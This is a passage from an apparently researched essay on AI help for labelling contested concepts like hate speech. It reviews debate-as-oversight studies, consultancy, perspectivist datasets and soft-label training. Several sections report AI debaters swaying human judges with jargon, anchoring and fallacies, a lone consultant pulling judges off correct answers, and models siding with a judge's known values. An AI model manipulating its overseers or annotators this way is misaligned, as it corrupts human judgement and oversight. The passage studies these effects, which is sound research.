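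The premise holds only if one answer is better than the other, and for a contested concept "better" could mean several things. If it means that the answer follows from a written guideline, debate looks promising, because quoting the guideline can refute a debater who misstates it.

It could mean the answer that most people would give. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a formal version of debate that treats human judgement as a source of random answers. For the bus comment, the answer might be "hateful" 40% of the time. A debater has to state that probability, and if the opponent challenges it, the judge checks it by collecting more answers. Evidence can therefore settle whether about 40% of people would call the comment hateful, although "hateful" itself is neither true nor false on this approach, and a persuasive argument about the nature of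 hatred would be irrelevant.

It could also mean the answer the annotator would give after reflection. Hearing both sides might well help the annotator reach that answer by bringing up considerations they had forgotten. But an annotator misled by a clever argument will also report having thought it over.

The rules of debate also suit proofs better than they suit weighing evidence. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater who makes one flawed argument, even if the debater's other arguments stand. They recognise that this is awkward when a case combines several pieces of weak evidence. Judgements about hatred often combine the target, the tone and the likely effect, so someone who rejects one argument for the label "hateful" may reasonably keep the label because of the others.

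In the original proposal, the judge should reward a debater who shows that the question can't be settled, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. This rule suits contested concepts rather well, because a debater could argue that reasonable people disagree about the bus comment. None of the experiments below let judges decide that a question couldn't be settled.

### Disputed claims with checked answers

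Early results depended heavily on what the debaters and the judge each knew. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) notes that one-turn and two-turn debates had not helped people answer questions about a story. In its own longer debates, the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better than with consultancy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that this worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4, and that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not significantly improve on asking a weak AI judge the question directly.

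In a more recent study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), AI judges used debate to produce reward labels for training. Debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the bus comment, the AI has no hidden text, and nobody can say what it would mean to be better at the task.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong prior views. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to act as judges. The judges assessed 121 claims, first marking each true or false and giving a confidence score. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with citations, and the judge could question either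 one. In a consultancy session, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. After either type of session, the judge decided again.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so there is less evidence than the number of sessions suggests.

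These people disagreed about COVID-19, but the claims they judged had correct answers, which experts had checked against journal articles. The two groups began the debate sessions with almost the same accuracy, 64% and 62%. Their general views apparently had little effect on how accurately they judged these claims, so the study is a weak test of whether debate can overcome a strong conviction. Annotators who divide along political lines over hate speech would be a harder test.

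For labelling, how often judges changed their answers is more informative than their scores. The published figures imply that judges switched about 60% of the time when the consultant opposed their first answer. They switched in 75% of these cases when the consultant was right and 51% when it was wrong. Overall, judges changed their answer in about 37% of consultancy sessions and 26% of debate sessions. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions.

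Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with newer debaters. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though those judges became more confident.

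The improvement in the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be a return towards the average. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. By a rough calculation, those groups are too small to establish the nine-point difference in final accuracy. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

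Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's score, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the score of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Results obtained with human judges may therefore not hold when a developer replaces those judges with AI to save money.

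Human judges gained most from voting. When Carro and colleagues combined separate judgements made after the debate, giving confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the case after the debate added nothing. The voting result is mildly encouraging for annotation projects, which usually have several people label each comment separately.

### Checking an answer that people have already seen

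An annotator who sees the AI's label before any arguments may not judge the arguments evenly. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on this, using two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered these questions unaided.

In the first, 192 people discussed the questions with GPT-3.5. Half also saw a one-turn debate, with an AI-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also saw the debate were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The arguments may have helped a little, but both groups would have scored at least as well on average by copying the model's answers.

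In the second experiment, which had no debate, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answers, which they were told were mostly but not always correct, and then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%.

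People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but a good check should lower confidence in a wrong answer. Several participants said they concluded that the AI was correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. That conclusion was partly a reasonable inference from what they knew about the AI's accuracy and partly a result of poor guidance. Specialists reviewed the research questions for the items GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

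Finding nothing to contradict the AI would be even weaker evidence that its label is right when the concept is contested. People can find reasons to call the bus comment either hateful or an ordinary complaint, depending on which they look for.

The same researchers reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot fewer messages (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. The researchers suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

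That strategy can look like oversight. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55%, while a chatbot gets 70% right. If the person answers what they know and copies the chatbot elsewhere, the pair can expect to score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% without checking any arguments. The evidence that participants used this strategy is indirect, since people may also write more messages about harder questions. Message counts did not predict accuracy on the questions about a long story, which participants had no time to read properly.

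Annotators can follow the same strategy with the bus comment, but it doesn't have the same benefit. Annotators with a settled view keep it, while the others adopt the AI's view, which the dataset then records as their own.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

Debate is supposed to protect judges because an opponent can expose bad arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested this with detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Each rewrite either repeated an early claim to create an anchor, added fallacies, used professional jargon or made the speeches longer. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

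The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped whichever side used it, including the side accusing an innocent person. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which of them works.

The researchers tested each debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and so overstate the effect of careless jargon. But debate training also selects whatever arguments win, so this screening may be similar to the selection a trained debater goes through.

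If the same shift occurred on the bus comment, the share of annotators choosing "hateful" would rise from 40% to 48.6%. The chance that a majority of a five-person panel chose "hateful" would rise from 32% to 47%, even though the annotators would have seen arguments for both sides and no false statements of fact.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two that put the culprit's accuser first may have been easier. From these figures, judges appear to have done little better than chance overall.

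Noticing the manipulation may have helped. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only 30% identified it. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. An annotator judging whether a comment is hateful has no physical evidence, such as a footprint or a missing key, to rely on.

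### Debates on subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on questions with no answer key. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models for their position on each question several times, changing the wording, and kept the 145 questions on which each model kept the same position across wordings. The models then debated one another, and the judge was a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a person.

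The judge mostly chose the same side, whoever argued for it. Its verdicts on a given question agreed about 85% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. The researchers suggest that the judge's prior leaning played a large part. Some positions may also have been easier to defend, and the researchers probably made stable verdicts more likely by dropping the questions on which models wavered. If a judge returns the same verdict almost regardless of who argues each side, the arguments add little to the answer it would have given without them.

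Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had consistently given beforehand. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the premise of debate, because they treat lying as defending what one believes to be false. The result is a concern when the concept is contested, because a model's usual answer about the bus comment reflects its training. If the model argues for that answer more persuasively, the debate favors it without showing that it is right.

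When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's usual position, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. In these debates, the opponent had to argue the other side. Under the original rules, both systems could pick the side the annotator favoured, and the annotator would then read two arguments for a view they already held.

Speaking order mattered here too, but the AI judge favored whoever spoke second, while the human judges of the detective stories seemed to favor the first speaker. A developer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that it always favors the same position. It is safer to vary the order between annotators.

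### Letting the AI systems settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two AI systems with different answers try to agree instead of competing. In each round, the systems look for the crux, meaning the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds. A weaker AI judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

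On 620 expert-level exam questions that only one of the two systems had answered correctly, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 57.0% after reading two independent arguments, and 49.2% with debate. The back-and-forth of debate therefore seems to have made judges less accurate on these questions. This method's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges and disappeared for stronger ones.

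The two systems reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in one set of tests the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so it provided almost no oversight. Most of the remaining errors must have come from pairs that agreed on the wrong answer, a danger that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

With exam questions, people can later check the answer key and discover that a consensus was false. But if two AI systems agreed that the bus comment was hateful, the question would look settled to the annotator even though people split four to six on it, and no later check could show that the agreement was false. Searching for the crux could still be useful if the process stopped once it was found. An annotator might learn that the two readings differ over whether regretting the loss of a common language counts as hostility, and then decide without knowing what the AI systems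 would have concluded.

### Does a second advocate protect the annotator?

The case for showing both sides is strongest when the alternative is one persuasive advocate. Suppose half the annotators decide by the arguments, while the other half vote as they would have anyway, 40% of them for "hateful". If a lone advocate for "hateful" persuades 90% of the first half, the overall share voting "hateful" is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. If two evenly matched advocates split the first half equally, the share is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. Annotators who hear both sides also learn that the label is disputable, which a confident suggestion can hide.

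The argument against showing both sides is that the two opponents may share a framing. One AI system might argue that the writer of the bus comment hates the newcomers, and the other that the writer is only angry with the council. They disagree about the label, but both assume that it depends on the writer's intention. An annotator who would have asked how the comment affects a refugee reading it ends up judging the writer's intention instead. In Gallie's terms, the two systems have ranked the features of the concept before the annotator could.

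This risk is greater when both debaters are copies of one model, as they were in Rahman and colleagues' study and in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. Holland and colleagues point out that even in a debate that produces the right verdict, the debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The format also narrows the question, because a debate between "hateful" and "not hateful" has no one arguing for "offensive but not hateful", or for the view that the answer depends on the thread.

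These experiments recorded which answer judges chose, but none measured whether judges adopted a framing that both sides shared. Such a framing, like a single explanation, could narrow the reasons behind judges' answers without changing the answers.

If annotators are going to see arguments, two advocates are probably safer than one, but the evidence does not show that two are safer than none. Using different models for the advocates, varying the speaking order and letting annotators reject the question would reduce the risk from both advocates sharing a framing, although nobody has shown by how much.

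### What carries over from facts to concepts

A lone consultant's influence on judges should carry over to contested labels, because it doesn't depend on there being a right answer. Judges of the COVID-19 claims often gave in to the consultant even when their own answer was correct. With contested labels, they would have less basis for resisting, since no source could prove the consultant wrong.

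Rhetoric probably sways labellers as well. The detective-story debates changed people's verdicts while the evidence stayed the same, and the judges who relied on physical evidence did best. The order of the arguments is also likely to affect labels, though the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The finding that people change their answers less often after a debate than after a consultancy may also hold for contested concepts. With the COVID-19 claims, keeping a first answer was good when the answer was right. With the bus comment, however, keeping it shows only that the annotator was not persuaded, perhaps because they had thought the question through or perhaps because they were stubborn.

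The gains in accuracy do not carry over to contested concepts. A rise from 63.2% to 70.1% means that more people reached the answer experts had verified, but if the share choosing "hateful" rose from 40% to 47%, there would be no verified answer to show whether that was an improvement. The success of AI systems in reaching agreement does not carry over either, because two models may agree about a contested concept only because they learned the same interpretation of it.

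Debate is still useful for the factual questions that bear on a contested one. Two AI systems could argue about whether the writer was quoting someone else, whether the town had consulted its residents, or whether the guideline exempts complaints about numbers. Annotators could check those arguments against the thread, the council's records and the guideline, and then decide for themselves whether the comment is hateful.

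## Keeping disagreement in the dataset

Whatever help the annotators had, the developer ends up with ten labels for the bus comment, four "hateful" and six "not hateful", and has to decide how much of this disagreement to keep. Most projects keep only the majority label and discard the four "hateful" ones. For more than a decade, a growing number of researchers have argued for keeping all ten, and have built datasets and models that preserve the disagreement.

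### From CrowdTruth to perspectivism

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) called the ideal of a single correct label a fallacy. They proposed asking many people about the same sentence and using the spread of answers to measure the range of reasonable interpretations. They also claimed that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely related to consensus. A developer can use the method without accepting that claim. Someone who thinks the bus comment really is hateful, and that six annotators got it wrong, still has reason to record the disagreement.

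Their approach, CrowdTruth, grew into a set of quality scores. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, point out that a careless annotator, an unclear text and a confusing set of labels can all produce disagreement, so nobody can judge one without allowing for the other two. Their method gives every annotator, text and label a score between 0 and 1. All the scores start at 1, and a program recalculates each from the others until they stabilize.

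In the first round, the clarity score of the bus comment is its raw agreement, 0.47. Annotators' scores depend on how often they agree with others, and agreement on clear texts counts for more. Dissenting on the bus comment therefore lowers an annotator's score less than dissenting on a comment that everyone else reads the same way. The final score for "hateful" is the share of annotators who chose it, weighted by their own scores. If the four who chose it end up with scores of 0.5 and the other six with 0.8, its final score is 2.0/6.8, or 0.29, instead of the unweighted 0.40.

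This is a good defence against people who click at random. But someone with an unusual but consistent view of hatred also disagrees with others on many comments, and loses influence in the same way. Dumitrache and colleagues note that the agreement scores can reveal groups of like-minded annotators. A developer could therefore find such people, but their labels would still count for less.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, turned the idea into a programme called data perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many people's labels and then combine them into one, while strong perspectivists keep the labels separate through training and testing. Usage varies a little, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) ties the weak form to the belief that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer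 to it than others.

That belief matters most when there are many annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 110 works, describes a standard method from 1979 that assumes each text has a hidden correct label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. Suppose every annotator is right 70% of the time and both answers start out equally likely. If six annotators choose "not hateful" and four choose "hateful", the odds in favour of "not hateful" are (0.7/0.3)² to 1, so it is 84% likely to be correct. If 100 annotators split 60 to 40, the chance that "hateful" is correct falls to about one in 23 million. For a strong perspectivist, the extra 90 people only make it more certain that about 40% of people find the comment hateful.

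Strong perspectivists don't deny that factual questions have correct answers, so a project checking figures in emissions tables has no reason to preserve every wrong reading. The harder objection is that a website must either hide the bus comment or leave it up. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, accept that models usually have to produce one output. A website that keeps the votes can still decide. It can start by hiding whatever more than half of people find hateful, then lower the threshold to 30% after complaints. If it had stored only majority labels, it would have to pay annotators again before lowering the threshold.

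Letting users choose personal filters doesn't avoid the decision either, since the company still has to decide when those filters are appropriate. A refugee whose filter hid the bus comment would still live among neighbours who had read it.

### What the dataset has to record

A soft label can show that 40% of annotators chose "hateful", but not who they were, what question they thought they were answering, or what was on their screens. The table gives an invented record for one annotator of the bus comment.

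| What to record | Example | What it lets the developer check |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | A7 | Whether the same people dissent on similar comments |
| Every answer, in order | "Hateful", then "not hateful" | Whether the annotator had a different view at first |
| Relevant background | Aged 30–39, moved to the country as an adult | Whether people the comment affects took part |
| Guideline version and stated purpose | Version 3, "we will use your labels to hide comments" | Whether everyone answered the same question |
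| Time taken | 22 seconds | Whether the annotator had time to read the comment |
| AI output shown | Model version, suggested label, full explanation, moment it appeared | Whether the label is blind |

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran points out that majority voting can produce inconsistent labels. Two sentences with similar content may get opposite labels because different people labelled them, even if each person was consistent. If the dataset includes annotator identifiers, a developer can see that the labels differ because the annotators did, not because anyone changed their mind.

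The record should include the stated purpose of the labelling task because it affects annotators' answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and others in which annotators were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. Fleisig and colleagues also want developers to document how they recruited annotators, how many items each one labelled, and which annotators they removed and why.

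Standard formats already cover some of this. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotator demographics. The common format of the LeWiDi competition, described below, has fields for identifiers and separate labels. It has no field specifically for AI output, but a developer could put that under "other info".

### Deep and broad datasets

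In DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations from which Oesterling and colleagues inferred annotators' policies, unusually many people judged each example. Other perspectivist datasets cover many more examples, with far fewer labels for each. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer.

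| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Labels per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123, in the US | 123 |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173, in the US and India | 60–70 |
| MultiPICo | 18,778 posts with replies, in nine languages, labelled for irony | 506 | About 5 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 27,665 posts from the social network Gab | 18 | About 3 |

Every annotator in DICES-350 judged every conversation, so differences between annotators can't come from seeing different material. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Having everyone judge every conversation takes a lot of work. At the median time of two minutes per conversation, the 43,050 ratings add up to roughly 1,400 hours for 350 conversations.

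Each annotator answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. One "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe", whether the annotator objected only to a political remark or feared violence. The dataset keeps the separate answers, so other researchers can combine them differently.

Safety experts also labelled the DICES-350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts called 30% unsafe that the majority called safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. A developer with only the crowd's majority labels would treat about 105 conversations as safe that the experts thought unsafe. A developer with only the experts' labels wouldn't know that most of the annotators had seen no problem with those conversations.

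A broad dataset gives a much rougher picture of each example. If 40% of people would call a comment hateful, a panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, making the comment look uncontested. With the 104 annotators kept for the DICES analysis, the 95% margin of error on that share is about nine percentage points.

Those researchers excluded 19 people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but left their ratings in the released data, where others can check the decision. Speed and repetition are better grounds for exclusion than dissent, but careful people make mistakes too. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and others in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

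A calculation shows how that could affect a soft label. Suppose everyone has a settled opinion but picks the wrong button with probability e. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 25% when e is about 0.15. A comment that nobody thinks hateful would get a soft label of about 0.15 from slips alone, and a soft label of 0.4 would mean that about 36% of people actually think the comment hateful. The bus comment would still be divisive. But a developer who treated every 15% minority as a suppressed perspective would often be preserving mistakes. Projects therefore need repeat labels or the other tests for separating error from variation.

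Detailed records also threaten annotators' privacy. Only 13 of the 104 DICES annotators were multiracial, and dividing them by two genders and three age groups leaves about two people in each combination. Anyone who knew that a particular person had taken part might be able to identify their 350 judgements, many of them on racial or political topics. The annotators consented to the collection of their details and could decline to answer any question. Even so, the risk is greatest for people with rare combinations of traits, who are often the people whose views a perspectivist most wants to include.

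### Training a model on divided labels

Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. If q is the model's probability for "hateful" and s is the soft label, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

L = −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q).

For the bus comment, s is 0.4. The slope of the loss is −0.4/q + 0.6/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.4. If the developer uses the majority label instead, s is 0 and the loss is −ln(1 − q), which keeps falling as q approaches 0.

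| Model's probability of "hateful" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.20 |

The model therefore learns to predict 0.4 from the soft label and 0 from the majority label. The loss at 0.4 is still 0.67 because no single probability can match all ten people's labels when they disagree.

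In practice, a model learns from many similar comments labelled by different panels, so training on majority labels might teach it to predict the probability that most of a panel votes "hateful", which is 0.32 with panels of five and 0.02 with panels of 101. Majority labels from small panels preserve some disagreement by accident, and adding annotators to each panel removes it.

Researchers test such a model by measuring how far its predicted shares are from the annotators' shares. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences. If a model predicts 0.1 for "hateful" and 0.9 for "not hateful", its distance from the annotators' shares of 0.4 and 0.6 is |0.1 − 0.4| + |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.6. A model that predicts 0 for "hateful" and 1 for "not hateful" scores 0.8, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

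Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, compared the two kinds of training on four tasks, including hate speech and irony. They used another distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where 0 also means a perfect match. Soft-label training brought the predictions of both language models they tried closer to the human labels on every task. On the Gab posts, the divergence for one model fell from 0.388 to 0.052.

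Training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised the same model's F1 score against the majority labels from 49 to 72 out of 100. The gain was this large partly because the model trained on majority labels scored almost exactly what it would have got by never flagging anything. About 91% of the posts had the majority label "not hateful". Soft labels clearly helped there, but on abusive messages to chatbots, where annotators disagreed less, the same model's F1 was lower with them (49 against 61).

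The researchers also calculated their soft labels with a softmax function instead of dividing the votes by the number of voters. Applied to raw counts, softmax turns four votes against six into 0.12 instead of 0.4. Developers who want a soft label to mean a share of people should check how their software calculates it.

### Predicting individual annotators

A model trained only on soft labels can't represent that the four people who objected to the bus comment also object to most complaints about language. *Dealing with Disagreements* gives a model one output per annotator. The outputs share one analysis of the text, but each is trained only on its own annotator's labels. For the bus comment, four outputs might be close to 1 and six close to 0, and their average would give the soft label. On seven subjective tasks, this method matched or outperformed the baseline models, and the spread between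 the outputs reflected human disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

Giving each annotator a separate output becomes impractical with thousands of annotators, and the model has no output for a new one. Xu and Jurgens instead describe a model that represents each annotator as a set of numbers, so it can use what it learns about one person to predict how similar people will label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which used fewer resources and predicted better than modelling everyone separately. However, this method also has to assign a group to annotators who agree with nobody.

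Grouping people by demographic category is riskier. Suppose three of five immigrants and one of five other residents call the bus comment hateful. A model that learned "immigrants find this hateful" would misrepresent two of the five immigrants. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which race helped predict disagreement but gender and education did not. In that research, annotators' social media habits and their views on whether online toxicity is a problem helped a great deal. In DICES, even which group was most united depended on the measure. Latine annotators agreed with each other most on one measure, and White annotators on two others.

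A more recent method needs no separate model for each person. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model ten examples of how an annotator had labelled other texts, then asked it to predict that person's label for a new one. They repeated this for each annotator and combined the predictions into a soft label. The models reproduced individual annotators' habits. For example, one annotator used the middle of a rating scale much more than the others did, and the models did the same only when predicting that annotator's labels.

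But the models often predicted that everyone would agree when people were split. In one exchange, someone recalls an age of silver rupees when a person could live for a day on small coins, and someone else replies, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators read the reply as ironic, but it was one of the cases that looked so straightforward that the models predicted full agreement.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

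Ignatev and colleagues took part in LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements"), a competition where researchers compare such methods on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that 15 teams submitted predictions to the competition's third edition. The organisers used four datasets. Two were MultiPICo and the first-round labels from VariErr. The third contained about 7,000 conversational replies that people rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and the fourth contained 500 pairs of questions that four people rated for similarity of meaning from −5 to 5.

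Teams could predict the share of annotators who would choose each label (Task A), the label each annotator would choose (Task B), or both. For irony and inference, the organisers scored Task A by Manhattan distance and Task B by the proportion of wrong predictions, with adjustments for inference because annotators could choose several labels. For the rating scales, they used measures that penalise a prediction more the further it is from the real rating. The table compares the best result with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer, and lower scores are better.

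| Dataset | Task A, best result | Task A, baseline | Task B, best result | Task B, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (MultiPICo) | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Inference (VariErr) | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Similar questions | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |

A team called Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks. It trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, trained it again on each competition dataset, and put as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into the prompt. Ignatev and colleagues came second. Systems improved most over the baseline on the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. The leading systems on those datasets used the explanations.

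The irony data are closer to what a website would have, with many annotators and a few labels for each comment. The best system got 28.9% of individual judgements wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% from always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. The best Task A score, 0.422, means that the predicted share was off by 21 percentage points on average.

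Some of that error is unavoidable with panels of about five people. If exactly 40% of people would call a text ironic, a model that predicted 40% would still differ from a five-person panel's result by 17 points on average. The models therefore have less room to improve than the scores suggest, and nobody can tell from such small panels how good the best models are.

Opt-ICL found that annotators' past labels produced large gains, while demographic details added almost nothing. Another team, using a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. If past labels are usually enough, a developer could protect privacy by leaving out demographics and keeping only coded identifiers. But then nobody could check whether any immigrants had labelled a dataset about immigration.

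The competition also tested predictions only for people whose earlier labels the systems had been given, so it gives no evidence that a model can predict how someone new would read the bus comment.

### Unusual annotators are harder to predict

Perspectivist models seem to represent minority views, their intended purpose, least well for the people who dissent most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. Each annotator's disagreement score is the average share of other annotators who chose a different label. On the bus comment, each of the four dissenters differs from six of the nine others (0.67), and each of the six in the majority differs from four (0.44).

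Error was the squared difference between prediction and label, scaled so that the largest possible error is 1. It rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). Answering 0.5 to every yes-or-no question would give an error of 0.25, so the effect is modest for most people but larger for those far from the norm. Leaving out any one family of algorithms made little difference to the result.

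A model with no information about individuals is bound to show this pattern. If it predicts 0.4 for everyone on the bus comment, its squared error is 0.36 for each of the four who said "hateful" and 0.16 for each of the six who didn't. Perspectivist models are meant to close that gap by learning each person's habits, but the result shows that they don't close it completely. This isn't evidence that they mispredict sincere dissenters in particular, because people who click at random also disagree with others a lot, and no algorithm could predict their labels.

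Annotators who had supplied fewer labels were not significantly harder to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues consider this good news for people who want to share less data, but they warn that they observed only a correlation and didn't test what happens when someone withholds labels.

They also suggest that developers who want better predictions should work on guidelines that increase agreement. This is sound advice for a prescriptive task, but for a contested concept it would improve the model's score by removing the disagreement that the dataset was supposed to record.

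### How AI help can erase the record

All these methods assume that the labels express the annotators' own views. Schroeder and colleagues warn in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that giving annotators a model's suggestions will probably reduce the variation between their labels. An ordinary project might accept some loss of variation in return for speed, but a perspectivist project collects labels in order to record that variation.

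If half the annotators adopt a suggestion of "not hateful" for the bus comment, a model trained on the resulting soft label moves to 0.2 instead of 0.4. The training works as intended, but the model learns a mixture of human opinion and the AI's suggestion. The loss of disagreement could be greatest on comments where it isn't obvious from the text, if the suggestions come from models that predict everyone will agree, as they did with "How old are you?" *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent evidence that the spread of labels from language models only partly matches human disagreement, so a developer can't reliably use AI annotators to restore the missing variation.

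When annotators see AI suggestions, methods designed to protect disagreement can work against those who keep their own view. Annotators who ignore the suggestions disagree more with those who follow them, so CrowdTruth's scoring may give them less weight as low-quality workers. A method that groups annotators by agreement may put those who defer to the AI in one group and treat the AI's reading as a human perspective. A model with one output per annotator will learn each person's deference as if it were that person's own view of what counts as hateful.

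The finished labels don't show how much AI suggestions influenced the annotators. A soft label of 0.2, or two "hateful" votes out of ten, could mean that 20% of people find the comment hateful and nobody saw a suggestion. It could also mean that 40% do and half the annotators adopted a suggested label of "not hateful", or that 10% do and one annotator in nine adopted a suggested label of "hateful".

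Recording exactly what each annotator saw rules out the first history, but if everyone saw the same suggestion before answering, it can't distinguish between the other possible mixtures of opinion and deference. Telling those apart requires some annotators to see a different suggestion or none. The developer has to arrange this before labelling starts, because people who have read the AI's answer can no longer label that comment blind.

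## Testing whether human judgement is still independent

A developer who plans ahead can keep some annotators from seeing the AI's output and compare their labels with everyone else's. The comparison shows how much the AI changed the labels. It is harder to tell whether the AI made them worse, because nobody has a correct label for the bus comment.

### Why accuracy and agreement are not enough

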